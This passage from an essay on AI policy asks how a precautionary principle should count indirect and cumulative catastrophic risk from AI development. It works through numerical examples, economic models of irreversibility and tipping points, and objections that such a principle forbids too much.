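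Developing AI now could also make later development less likely. Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that rapid automation might cause enough social unrest to bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that automation also makes existing uses of AI harder to roll back, and say they are unsure how to weigh the two effects. Suppose the unrest matters more, so that the chance of continuing is 60 per cent after a year of rapid automation and 70 per cent after a pause. The added risk is then 0.2 − 0.6, or minus 0.4 points, so developing for another year would be safer.

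The original article describes a more extreme case, in which a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Since no disaster occurs, nobody intervenes, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. The technology reduced the direct risk but increased the indirect risk. Cappelen and colleagues do not infer that people should let such disasters happen, because preventing one accident certainly prevents its harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But anyone who counts the indirect effects of development must also count those that favour it, so the claim that development makes stopping harder is a claim about the balance of these effects.

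### Total risk and added risk

In the worked example, developing and pausing each carry a total risk well above 1 per cent, so the principle forbids both if it applies to total risk. If it applies to the risk added relative to pausing, it forbids only developing.

Vredenburgh's wording fits total risk better, because it rules out policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm whether or not the policies cause that likelihood. The reply refers to raising the chance of future harms, which suggests added risk. It gives no numbers, so it can leave open which kind of risk is meant.

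A rule that forbids every option gives no guidance, but the list of options may be too short. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers read the precautionary principle as a rule for setting up a decision, with a further rule then used to choose. On this reading, caution means identifying every available option and describing the possible outcomes in enough detail to capture every difference that matters. This supports counting indirect risk, because a choice's effect on later choices is part of its outcome. Officials should also ask whether they could do more than pause for a year.

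Suppose they could sign a treaty that leaves only a 10 per cent chance of further development. The total risk would be 0.6 per cent. A principle applied to total risk would forbid both developing and merely pausing, but permit the treaty. The reply similarly calls for a ban rather than a one-year pause. In this example, any measure would be acceptable if it brought the chance of further development below one in six and carried no serious danger of its own.

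The treaty complicates the idea of added risk, because the amount added depends on the alternative used for comparison. Development adds 1.4 points compared with a pause and 5 points compared with the treaty. The pause adds 3.6 points compared with the treaty, even though nobody builds anything dangerous during it. A government that could have signed the treaty but only paused has left its citizens in more danger than it had to. Anyone who applies the principle to added risk therefore has to say which alternative is the baseline, and a company and a campaigner are unlikely to choose the same one.

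### After the point of no return

Now suppose that after two more years of development, society depends on AI almost completely. The chance of continuing is 98 per cent after another year of development and 97 per cent after a pause. The direct risk is still 0.2 per cent and the later risk still 6 per cent. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.06, or 0.26 percentage points. The exact figure is about 0.25, because the later risk matters only if society survives this year. The added risk compared with pausing is now far below the trigger, so the principle no longer forbids development.

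The total risk has meanwhile risen to about 6.1 per cent with development and 5.8 per cent with a pause. Two years earlier, when the total was lower, the principle forbade a year of development. It now allows one because the years in between have made stopping so unlikely.

One can defend this result. We would lose a year of benefits by pausing and reduce the danger by a quarter of a point, so it is hard to see why a cautious government should insist on a pause. Foresight is similarly of little use to the person in Collins's example, whose present choice makes no difference. On this defence, the low figure means that pausing for a year has become a poor way of making AI safer, not that AI is safe.

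The defence still leaves companies with an unpleasant incentive. A company that dislikes the principle can escape it by making its products indispensable as fast as possible, and can then truthfully tell the regulator that another year changes very little. The regulator also can't tell from the added risk alone how hard it has become to stop. If the chance of continuing is 11 per cent after development and 10 per cent after a pause, the formula again gives 0.26 points, but that society could still stop easily. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator has to look at the chance of continuing after a pause, which is 10 per cent in this case and 97 per cent in the earlier one.

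Applying the principle to total risk avoids this oversight and correctly counts the situation as unacceptable, but it leaves the government with no acceptable option. The pause is forbidden too, because its total risk is 5.8 per cent, and by the definition of a point of no return, nobody will accept what it would take to bring the risk below 1 per cent.

If the principle applies to added risk, even a much larger danger would not restore the ban. If continued development carried a 90 per cent risk, another year of it would still add only about 0.9 percentage points, because a pause would barely lower the chance of continuing. The principle has to take effect before that chance levels off.

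### Why a trigger can come too late

The claim about triggers is that the accumulated risk will exceed the permitted level at some point. It doesn't cover whether people will still be able to stop. The next table puts the earlier figures into a six-year sequence. Dependence on AI grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all because little is left to add. The fourth year is the first worked example, and the sixth is the example from after the point of no return.

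| Year | Chance of continuing after a pause | Chance of continuing after development | Risk added by the year | Direct risk run since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 65% | 0.5 points | 0.2% |
| 2 | 62% | 70% | 0.7 points | 0.4% |
| 3 | 66% | 78% | 0.9 points | 0.6% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 1.4 points | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 98% | 0.8 points | just under 1% |
| 6 | 97% | 98% | 0.3 points | 1.2% |

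An official who keeps a perfect running total of direct risk will permit five years of development and refuse the sixth. This official knows exactly when the trigger point arrives, which solves the practical problem that the reply concedes. But the refusal achieves almost nothing, because development has a 97 per cent chance of resuming. An official who also counts indirect risk refuses the fourth year. A pause then has only a 30 per cent chance of ending development for good, but that is ten times the chance in the sixth year.

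The reply presents snowballs and triggers as separate considerations, but in this example the trigger is of practical use only to someone who also counts the snowball effect. If a society could always stop without unacceptable losses, it could wait until the running total reached the limit. If there is a point of no return, the society may pass it before the total reaches the limit, even if the limit on direct risk is correct and exactly measured.

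The snowball effect also matters only if later development is dangerous. If the risk of continued development is only 0.1 per cent, it hardly matters how firmly this year's choice commits people to continuing. Societies often commit themselves to harmless technologies, and a cautious person has no reason to object.

### How much of the scope problem remains

The reply corrects one assumption behind the scope problem, since a regulator can decide about a single year and still consider what happens afterward. The principle's scope determines which choices the regulator judges together, but not how far ahead to follow the consequences of each. Vredenburgh's premise that an individual choice adds very little risk may therefore be false even on a narrow scope, as it is in the fourth year of the table.

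But that year exceeded the trigger only because society's dependence on AI rose so steeply. Indirect risk can also build up in small steps, just as direct risk can. Suppose dependence rises steadily. In the first year, the chance of continuing is 40 per cent after a pause and 52 per cent after development, and both figures increase by 6 points every year. By the eighth year they are 82 and 94 per cent. Every year of development raises the chance of continuing by 12 points compared with a pause, and so adds 0.2 + 0.72, or 0.92 points of risk, which is always below the trigger. A regulator could count indirect risk correctly every year and never find a reason to stop, even as the chance of continuing rose to 94 per cent.

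The steps may also be much smaller than a year. Cappelen and colleagues consider each year that humanity continues to develop AI, which combines the choices of every company and government. Vredenburgh was thinking of a single decision to develop or deploy a system. If the fourth year's 1.4 points are divided equally among 500 such decisions, each adds less than 0.003 points of direct and indirect risk combined. An official who reviews one system at a time will find nothing to refuse. A year of all humanity's research may be the better unit, but the snowball effect doesn't show that it is.

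The figure for later risk also depends on how many years it covers. The 6 per cent came from about 31 years of further development. An official who looks only five years ahead would put the later risk at about 1 per cent, and the fourth year would then add just 0.4 points. Over a thousand years, 0.2 per cent a year comes to more than 86 per cent. Even the first year in the table would then add more than 4 points, assuming one year's pause could still affect what people do a thousand years later, which seems doubtful. So a version of Vredenburgh's worry about short-sighted politicians remains, because they can accept that indirect risk counts but leave out most of it by looking only a few years ahead.

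### Counting the same harm every year

One might naturally suspect that this way of counting is unfair to development. Harm that might occur in 20 years counts against developing this year. If people develop anyway, the same harm counts against developing next year, and again the year after.

The overlap occurs in the example of steadily growing dependence. Counted separately, the eight years add 0.92 points each, or about 7.4 in total. Yet compared with pausing in the first year, all eight years together raise the risk by only about 4.8 points. Of these, 1.6 come from direct risk and 3.2 from the rise in the chance of continuing from 40 to 94 per cent. The totals differ because each year's forecast already includes some of the next year's effect. After the first year of development the chance of continuing is 52 per cent, partly because a second year of development may follow. In the second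 year, the regulator compares developing with pausing, which would lower the chance to 46 per cent. The 6 points between 46 and 52 are therefore counted in both years.

Whether it is a mistake to count the same catastrophe in more than one year depends on what the regulator does with the figures. A smoker might be able to prevent the same lung cancer by quitting at 30 or at 40. The cancer is a reason to quit at 30 and, if the smoker doesn't, a reason to quit at 40. Counting it both times is correct because either decision could prevent it. Likewise, a regulator who decides one year at a time can count the same future catastrophe in each decision, as long as stopping that year would make it less likely.

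Adding the yearly figures together is a mistake because the total can include the same harm more than once. In that case, a government that stops when its running total of added risk reaches a limit will stop too early. A government that charged companies for the risk added each year would eventually charge them for more risk than they had created.

A running total can avoid the overlap by measuring everything from one fixed baseline, which in the same example could be a pause in the first year. The total is the direct risk so far plus 6 per cent of the rise in the chance of continuing since that baseline. After one year it is 0.2 + 0.72, or 0.92 points. After two years it is 0.4 + 1.08, or about 1.5 points, so the government should refuse the second year. With a running total of direct risk alone, the government would not have stopped until the sixth year, and with a fresh calculation each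 January it would never have stopped.

The reply does not propose such an account, but the account would join the two halves of the argument, because the risk accumulates towards a trigger and the snowball effect is part of what accumulates. The government would then have to defend its choice of baseline. An official who starts a new account every January, with that year's pause as the baseline, gets 0.92 points every time and never has to stop. Preventing this requires a reason for the account to go back to the first year, and neither the precautionary principle nor the snowball effect provides one.

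## The economists' view: keep options open and limit early action

Economists who study irreversible damage compare whole plans by expected value, and a plan's value includes everything that follows from its first step. Their calculation therefore includes both indirect risk and the benefits of development from the start, without needing a trigger or a first year to count from.

Most of this work concerns pollution and the loss of wilderness. Economists give two reasons for restraint. It keeps options open until people know more, and an early limit can stop later decision-makers from going too far. Economists have spent fifty years refining the argument about options. The argument for limits is newer, and the two economists who developed it have revised their conclusion several times.

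### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

The usual test of a project is whether its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry showed that this test can approve a project too early when the project is irreversible and better information is on the way. Economists call this argument for waiting the "irreversibility effect."

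Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam. The dam would bring a gain of 4 in the first period. In the second period it would bring either a gain of 20 or a loss of 16, with equal probability, depending on how valuable the wild valley turns out to be. By then the government will know which. It can build in either period, but nobody can restore a flooded valley.

| Plan | Expected value |
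|---|---|
| Build now | 4 + 10 − 8 = 6 |
| Never build | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build in the second period | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Wait, learn, build only if the news is good | 10 |

The dam passes the usual test, which compares building now with never building. But a government that waits has an expected gain of 10. It gives up the first gain of 4 for an even chance of avoiding a loss of 16, and that chance is worth 8.

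Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, divides the value of waiting into two parts. The government could get 2 just by building later, without learning anything. The other 8 come from the information, and economists call this the quasi-option value. Building now is better only if it is worth more than both parts together. Here it is worth 6 and waiting is worth 10, so waiting is better.

If no information were coming, waiting would be worth only 2 and the government should build at once. The OECD accordingly treats the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. The government should also build at once if it could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, because it would get the first gain and still avoid the loss, for a total of 14. Between these extremes, the degree of irreversibility depends on the cost of removal. If removal costs *c*,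 building now is worth 14 − *c*/2, since the government pays only after bad news. Building now is therefore better than waiting as long as *c* is below 8.

Traeger calls a decision-maker sophisticated if they anticipate that better information will guide the later choice. In the stricter sense, a sophisticated chooser also asks whether the information will in fact guide that choice. Suppose the next government, on hearing bad news, cancels the dam with probability *h* and otherwise builds it anyway. Waiting is then worth 2 + 8*h*, which exceeds 6 only if *h* is above one half. If *h* is zero, the information is worth nothing. The option value of pausing AI development for safety research likewise depends on successors who would act on the findings.

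### When the prospect of knowledge justifies less caution

The dam is an easy case because building it affects the future only by removing an option. *Option Value and Flexibility* points out that the classical result relies on this feature. The economist Larry Epstein studied the general case in 1980. Pollution is an example, since today's emissions directly worsen tomorrow's damage. In such a case, someone who expects to learn more may reasonably pollute more today and plan to cut back if the news is bad.

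Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, considered a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how severe the damage will be. They found that the prospect of learning more justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion.

Both terms describe the function *u* that gives the value of consuming an amount *c*. Absolute risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, measures how much a person dislikes a gamble. Absolute prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, measures how strongly a person prepares for an uncertain future, for example by saving. In a family of functions that economists often use, a single number γ determines both: risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1, so more risk-averse people, with γ of 1 or above,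 fail the condition. For example, the ratio of prudence to risk aversion is 3 when γ is 0.5 and 1.5 when γ is 2.

Two opposing effects explain the result. Better knowledge will let people reduce their exposure if the danger proves serious, which weakens the case for restraint now. But it also makes future consumption harder to predict today, because consumption will depend on what people learn, and prudent people prepare for that uncertainty by showing more restraint now. The condition determines which effect is stronger.

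Gollier (2002) found the reverse condition in a different model, where people learn how frequent losses are by observing whether losses occur. In this model, uncertainty raises initial prevention if and only if the ratio is below 2. A society with γ at 2 should therefore respond to uncertainty with more prevention, though the prospect of scientific progress gave it no reason to do so in the earlier model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists have recognized, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In the family of functions above, this unwillingness also corresponds to a high γ.

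Option value is therefore a strong reason to delay an irreversible, all-or-nothing step, such as publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to copy. It is a weaker guide to how much AI use to allow each year, because that depends on how the information arrives and on preferences that economists can only estimate.

### A tipping point that nobody sees

The dam is a single decision, whereas cumulative risk arises from a long series. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a decision-maker who chooses a level of activity *x* at every moment. The activity yields a payoff of

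**ζ*x* − *x*²/2**

per unit of time, where ζ*x* is the benefit, *x*²/2 is the cost, and ζ (zeta) measures how valuable the activity is. The payoff is highest at *x* = ζ, which is the short-sighted choice because it ignores the future. If ζ is 2, an activity level of 2 yields 2, a level of 1.8 yields 1.98, and a level of 1 yields 1.5. Slight restraint costs almost nothing, and even halving the activity costs only a quarter of the payoff.

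Past activity adds up to a stock that never shrinks, and the tipping point is at some level of this stock. In the 2026 version of the model, there is no danger below the tipping point. Beyond it, a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate Δ (delta) and ends all payoffs for good. If Δ is 0.1 a year, society has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first year beyond the tipping point and a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first ten. The decision-maker knows how likely each possible position of the tipping point is, but does not notice when the stock passes it.

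Once the decision-maker is certain that the tipping point has been passed, the best action is the short-sighted one, because the hazard rate stays at Δ whatever anyone does. A society that stops all activity faces the same danger as one that continues at full level, and also gives up a payoff of 2 a year. Passing the tipping point is still a disaster. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, endless activity at full level is worth 2/0.01, or 200, when it is safe, and 2/0.11, or about 18, with the hazard added.

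In this model, the tipping point also works like a point of no return. Because the stock is assumed never to shrink, no available action reduces the danger afterwards. Guillouet and Martimort suggest an extension in which the decision-maker can pay to reduce the stock. If the tipping point is known, the best response just after passing it may then be to keep activity low and try to bring the stock back below that point.

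### What ten safe years reveal

A decision-maker who cannot see the tipping point can still learn from survival. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the stock has already passed it, and that otherwise it lies well ahead. Imagine 1,000 societies in this position, with Δ at 0.1. In 300 of them the hazard is active, and about 110 of these survive ten years. All of the other 700 survive. Of the 810 survivors, 110 have an active hazard, so a society that has come through ten years should lower its estimate from 30 to about 14 per cent. The general formula, with *q* for the initial probability and *t* for the years without a catastrophe, is

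**q(t) = q e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q e^(−Δt)).**

This gives bygone risk a new use, as evidence about the present. The strength of this evidence depends on Δ. If the hazard beyond the tipping point is only 0.2 per cent a year, as in the earlier example of AI development, a clean record is very weak evidence. Ten safe years lower the estimate from 30 to 29.6 per cent, and fifty lower it only to 28 per cent.

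### Three effects on the best level of activity

When the decision-maker knows where the tipping point lies, only the irreversibility effect operates. Every unit of activity uses up some of the remaining distance to that point, so activity stays below the level a short-sighted decision-maker would choose. A unit uses up the same distance whenever it occurs, but early benefits are worth more than late ones, so the best plan starts with relatively high activity and reduces it as the tipping point approaches.

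Uncertainty adds what Guillouet and Martimort call the pseudo-learning effect. If no catastrophe has happened yet, the tipping point is probably still ahead, so the decision-maker becomes more careful because there is still safety to lose. Slower activity also gives the decision-maker more years of evidence by the time the stock reaches any given level. The learning is "pseudo" because the decision-maker receives no measurement or signal and observes only that no catastrophe has occurred.

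The end-of-support effect, by contrast, raises activity towards ζ. As the stock approaches the highest level at which the tipping point could lie, the decision-maker becomes almost certain that the stock has passed it, so there is little left to protect.

Guillouet and Martimort compare two cases numerically, with ζ at 2, a discount rate of 1 per cent and a very high Δ of 1. In the first case, the tipping point is known to lie at a stock of 10. In the second, there is a 90 per cent chance that the stock has already passed the tipping point at the start, and a 10 per cent chance that the tipping point lies at 10.

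| | Tipping point certainly at 10 | 90% chance of having passed it already |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the start | 0.59 | 1.85 |
| Activity just before the stock reaches 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Time when the stock reaches 10 | 24.7 | 18.3 |
| Activity afterwards | 2 | 2 |

Under uncertainty, the decision-maker starts with high activity because it is probably too late for caution. By time 4.9, the probability of having passed the tipping point falls from 90 to about 6 per cent, and from then on activity is lower than under certainty. The end-of-support effect is negligible here, about one part in 200,000. It is much stronger when the possible tipping points are spread over a continuous range, and activity then rises to ζ by the end of the range.

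A threshold rule can lead to the opposite policy. In the example with a 30 per cent prior, the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year falls from 2.9 per cent at the start to 1.3 per cent after ten safe years. A rule that forbids activity whenever this total risk exceeds 2 per cent would ban activity at the start and allow it later. The best plan in the model instead reduces activity over those years, because it depends on how much risk the next step can still affect rather than on the total.

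### Office-holders who forget

A single planner with a perfect memory could follow this plan, but governments change. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) examine what happens when each new office-holder ignores the evidence of past survival. They again assume that the tipping point lies either at the starting stock or at one higher level. The planner starts with probability *q* that it is already too late. Every office-holder, early or late, arrives with the same probability *p* and can commit to a level of activity only for an instant.

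After the ten safe years in the earlier example, the planner puts the probability at 14 per cent. A newcomer with *p* at 30 per cent has learned nothing, thinks it likelier that the damage is done, and sees less reason for restraint. The planner's best activity at stock *X* is

**ζ + W′(X) + [q′(X) / (1 − q(X))] × [W(X) − φ(X)].**

*W* is the expected value of continuing with the plan, and φ (phi) is what the plan would be worth if the hazard were already active. *W*′ is negative where the growing stock leaves less safety, which is the irreversibility effect. The last term, the pseudo-learning effect, is also negative, because *q* falls as society survives and because *W* exceeds φ. Office-holders who ignore survival leave out this term, so they show some restraint but less than they should.

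A constitution could respond with a cap on early activity. Guillouet and Martimort give a formula for it:

**cap = office-holders' first choice + [(p − q) / (1 − p)] × (W′ − φ′).**

Here *W* and φ refer to the path that office-holders will actually follow, and both slopes are measured at the start. The difference *W*′ − φ′ is negative if the higher tipping point is either near enough or far enough away. In either case, when office-holders are too pessimistic, with *p* above *q*, the formula puts the limit below what they would choose. If *q* is 10 per cent, the fraction is 0.29 when *p* is 30 per cent and 0.8 when *p* is 50 per cent. For a given difference in slopes, a larger fraction means a tighter limit.

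The result is narrower than the general case for early limits. The proof does not cover tipping points at intermediate distances, and the cap lasts only for an instant at the start, so applying it to a limit of several years is an extrapolation. An initial cap also helps only if office-holders are wrong at the outset as well as forgetful later. If *p* equals *q*, the fraction is zero and the formula gives no cap, even though later office-holders will ignore everything that could be learned from survival.

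If office-holders are wrong in the other direction, with *p* below *q*, the same formula can give a floor on activity. They underestimate the chance that it is too late and protect safety that may no longer exist. Guillouet and Martimort call this a reverse Precautionary Principle.

The model's terms "optimist" and "pessimist" can mislead when applied to AI. In the model, a pessimist thinks that the hazard is already active and that nobody can reduce it, while an optimist thinks that the danger still lies ahead and is therefore careful. In debates about AI, an optimist more often doubts that there will be any catastrophe. Nobody in the model holds that view, because all agree that enough activity will start the hazard. The model therefore gives no reason to force AI development on officials merely because critics find them too worried about the technology.

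### A verdict that kept changing

Guillouet and Martimort use the name "Precautionary Principle" for several kinds of restriction, including the cap. Their earliest account of the cap's value, *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (2019), concerns a single decision-maker who would like to promise low activity in later years but will want to raise it when those years come. A cap can enforce the promise, but it also prevents activity from responding to the stock as it grows. They concluded that this loss of flexibility always outweighs the gain, so a cap is "never optimal".

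Ten months later, Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, weighed the same gain against the same cost and reached a different result. They now found that a cap is worth having when society is unlikely to pass the tipping point early, because the decision-maker is tempted to start too high when the danger is distant. Their real-world example is Switzerland's 2017 vote to ban genetically modified crops for four years. To show how a lasting commitment can go wrong, they cite Austria's 1978 ban on nuclear power, which arguably came before its citizens worried much about greenhouse gases.

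The next two versions found too much caution instead of too little. In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2022), decision-makers who cannot commit themselves at all can still follow the best path if each expects the others to do so. Committing permanently to a rule based only on the stock makes matters worse, because activity stays too low. In the later version (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), office-holders cannot observe their predecessors' departures from the expected path, and they too are more cautious than they should be. Simulations suggested that the resulting loss to society is small. A cap would not help, since these office-holders already do less than would be best. The January 2026 version restored the case for a cap by assuming that office-holders have fixed, mistaken beliefs.

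These versions don't all answer the same question, since the restriction is sometimes a temporary limit, sometimes a permanent rule and sometimes just how cautious people behave. The change between 2019 and 2020 comes closest to a plain reversal. The irreversibility effect appears in every version, so this kind of model consistently supports restraint before a known tipping point. Whether it also supports a cap depends on what each version assumes about later decision-makers' mistakes. Anyone who proposes a cap on AI for this reason therefore needs separate evidence that officials will err on the side of boldness. Vredenburgh's comparison with climate policy is evidence of that kind, though it points to short-sightedness rather than fatalism.

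### From pollution to AI

Some of the model's assumptions suit AI at least as well as they suit pollution. Nobody knows at what level of capability or use AI would become seriously dangerous, and a society could pass that level without noticing. The model assumes that a catastrophe ends all further benefits, which is extreme for most pollution but matches the fear that AI might cause human extinction. Decisions about AI also fall to successive governments with imperfect memories.

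The stock is harder to translate to AI. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere whatever governments decide. Knowledge of how to build AI systems persists too, as do published models that anyone can copy. But a company can withdraw a system that runs on its own computers, and a hospital can stop using one. The assumption that the stock never shrinks is therefore reasonable if the danger comes from knowledge. If the danger comes from wide use, the extension that allows the stock to be reduced at a cost is a better guide, and passing the tipping point is no longer a reason to continue at full level.

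The assumption that the hazard stays constant beyond the tipping point is also doubtful. More powerful systems could raise it further, in which case restraint would remain valuable after the first jump. Guillouet and Martimort expect that allowing for several jumps would not change the general character of the best plan. They do not model the possibility that safety research lowers the hazard while development continues.

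The largest gap is the snowball effect, which the model leaves out. It holds ζ constant, so past activity never makes the next year's activity more valuable or harder to give up. AI development may well do both. Stopping completely loses ζ²/2 a year, so if dependence on AI raised ζ from 2 to 4, the annual loss from stopping would rise from 2 to 8. In the model, cutting activity is as easy in the thirtieth year as in the first, so Cappelen and colleagues cannot use it to support their claim that development makes stopping harder. It does provide a separate reason for early restraint, which would apply even if stopping never became harder.

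### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI itself disagree about the best pace, largely because they disagree about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) consider a new technology that promises faster growth in many sectors but may be open to disastrous misuse. Society learns about this danger over time, and sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. In their model, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later, as a longer record without disaster makes the technology look safer.

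They find, counterintuitively, that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Using it this year brings only this year's gains, while the damage from a disaster grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the harm. A uniform rule for every sector helps but generally does not fully correct this, because the danger differs between sectors.

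Joshua Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that such conclusions depend on how regulators learn. If they discover harms only by observing AI in real use, delaying adoption also delays that discovery. Gans finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if people can reverse the adoption later.

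Suppose, using the numbers from the dam, that a technology brings 4 now and later either 20 or −16 with equal probability, and that nobody can undo its use. If information arrives with time, waiting is worth 10 and full use now is worth 6. If information comes only from use, waiting is worth 2, because the society learns nothing by waiting. Full use is still worth 6, because the society learns of the harm too late to do anything about it. If full use were reversible, it would be worth 14.

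A trial can be better than either. If a tenth of full use is enough to reveal the harm, the society gains 0.4 now, expands to full use after good news, and suffers only a tenth of the damage after bad news. The trial is worth 0.4 + 10 − 0.8, or 9.6, almost as much as waiting for information that arrives by itself. So the chance to learn by use is a reason to adopt early, but only on the smallest scale that reveals the harm, which may be far below the scale companies would choose.

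Companies may also hold back in the hope of learning from one another. Guillouet and Martimort describe a model by Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) in which many people make irreversible decisions and learn from each other's experience. They act too late because none of them considers how useful their experience is to the rest. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt too early because others bear part of the harm. Which mistake is larger may depend on how AI is used. A company that tests a medical system produces knowledge for its competitors and bears much of the blame if patients are harmed, whereas a company whose system slightly weakens public trust bears almost none of that damage.

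Small trials are least informative about accumulative risk. A trial in one hospital can show that a system gives bad advice, but not what happens when most hospitals, banks and power grids depend on similar systems. Suppose the harm appears only once use reaches half its full level. A trial on that scale is worth 2 + 10 − 4, or 8, if the society can still stop there after bad news. If half use has already created so much dependence that full use will follow regardless, the value falls to 2 + 10 − 8, or 4, even though the trial reveals the harm just as clearly.

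## The view that such a principle forbids too much

The economists weigh the danger of catastrophe against everything development might bring. Under a precautionary principle, the weighing stops once the danger reaches the principle's trigger, and critics object that the principle then forbids too much, or even everything. Counting indirect risk makes the principle apply to more harms, so it could strengthen their objection.

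### Risks on both sides

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the principle, which he thinks no reasonable person could oppose. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argues that this version "leads in no directions at all". Regulation, inaction and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all.

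A rule against any step that might lead to deaths can forbid a regulator both from approving a new drug and from refusing it. Approving it may kill some patients through side effects, and refusing it may leave others to die of the disease.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and worry about whatever danger comes easily to mind. They also neglect the wider effects of regulation, a failure he calls "system neglect".

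The snowball argument is a partial answer to that last complaint. But an official who considers how development changes later choices, and ignores how a ban changes them, makes the mistake Sunstein describes.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions require a severe harm, and in the historical cases those risks were usually far from equal. This is a good answer to the general charge of paralysis, but it doesn't settle particular cases. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that requiring a minimum level of evidence cannot rule out contradiction, because the evidence that a precaution is harmful may reach that level too. For AI, it matters whether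 a ban could be as dangerous as the development it stops.

### What a ban would close off

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or would delay large improvements in millions of lives. Slowing it could do both. The harms described below are possibilities, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a ban delays by ten years a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year. Lifting the ban later would not reverse those million deaths. Whether they count depends on how severe a harm must be to trigger the principle. If a 1 in 100 chance of a thousand deaths is enough, the ban almost certainly triggers it. AI development may trigger it too, and then the principle forbids both options, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes. If only human extinction is severe enough, the million deaths don't count. The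 principle then gives a clear verdict, but a critic can fairly call it callous for excluding those deaths.

Steel rejects a defence of regulation which holds that a ban merely fails to save those patients, whereas reckless development kills people, and that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. A government acts when it regulates, so the harms its regulation causes fall under the duty not to harm. The case for regulating rests on the supposedly weaker duty to protect people.

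A ban could also make later development more dangerous. AI safety specialists would find other work, so fewer people would know how to control powerful systems if the ban failed. Computers might keep improving during the ban, so the first company to resume could make ten years' progress in one, leaving society no time to adapt.

The earlier formula for indirect risk left this out, because it used the same later risk of 6 per cent whether or not people paused. In that example, another year of development carried a total risk of about 5.6 per cent. Now suppose a ban has a 40 per cent chance of failing.

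| Risk of later development if the ban fails | Total risk under the ban | Compared with developing this year |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.4% | 3.2 points lower |
| 9% | 3.6% | 2 points lower |
| 15% | 6% | 0.4 points higher |
| 20% | 8% | 2.4 points higher |

The ban is safer than developing as long as the later risk stays below 14 per cent. If the ban had only a 10 per cent chance of failing, it would be safer as long as the later risk stayed below 56 per cent. A sudden jump in capability is therefore a strong objection only to a ban that will probably collapse.

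Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, answer the broader complaint that precaution gives up the gains from new technology. They argue that where failures spread from one system to another, the losses from delay often multiply, while the losses from acting early often only add up. For example, a pandemic lockdown works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. This is a good argument for the kind of measure they have in mind, such as extra safeguards after worrying interim test results. It supports a general ban less well, because lost economic growth compounds, and the losses from a failed ban would not simply add up if capability jumped.

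### Why added risk does not lead to paralysis

A 1 per cent limit on total risk still forbids both developing AI and pausing for a year. It also forbids this ban, which carries a total risk of 2.4 per cent, so a government with only these three options may not choose any of them.

A principle that limits added risk cannot have this result if officials compare options by the overall chance of catastrophe. The option with the lowest overall chance adds no risk compared with the others, so at least one option is always permitted. That option is the ban in the first row of the table and another year of development in the last row, where the principle forbids the ban because it adds 2.4 points.

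The comparison has to cover every catastrophe of the relevant severity. Suppose that development adds 1.4 points to the risk of an AI catastrophe, but a ban adds 1.2 points to the risk of an equally deadly pandemic, which AI would have helped to prevent. If officials apply the 1 per cent limit to each danger separately, they have to forbid both development and the ban. If they combine the dangers, development adds a net 0.2 points, which is below the limit, so they can decide by the ordinary benefits.

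Sunstein could reply that the principle now gives no help with the hardest decisions, where both options are dangerous. That is true, but the limit seems reasonable. If two options are almost equally likely to end in catastrophe, the wish to avoid catastrophe gives little reason to prefer one to the other. The principle still favors the safer option when the other is clearly more dangerous. Advocates of a ban then have to show that AI is such a case, and they cannot do so by listing only the dangers of development.

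### Gardiner's conditions and Steel's tests

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the conflict by restricting the principle to cases that meet certain conditions. His starting point is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is far too timid. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore uses the rule only if four conditions hold, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

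- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

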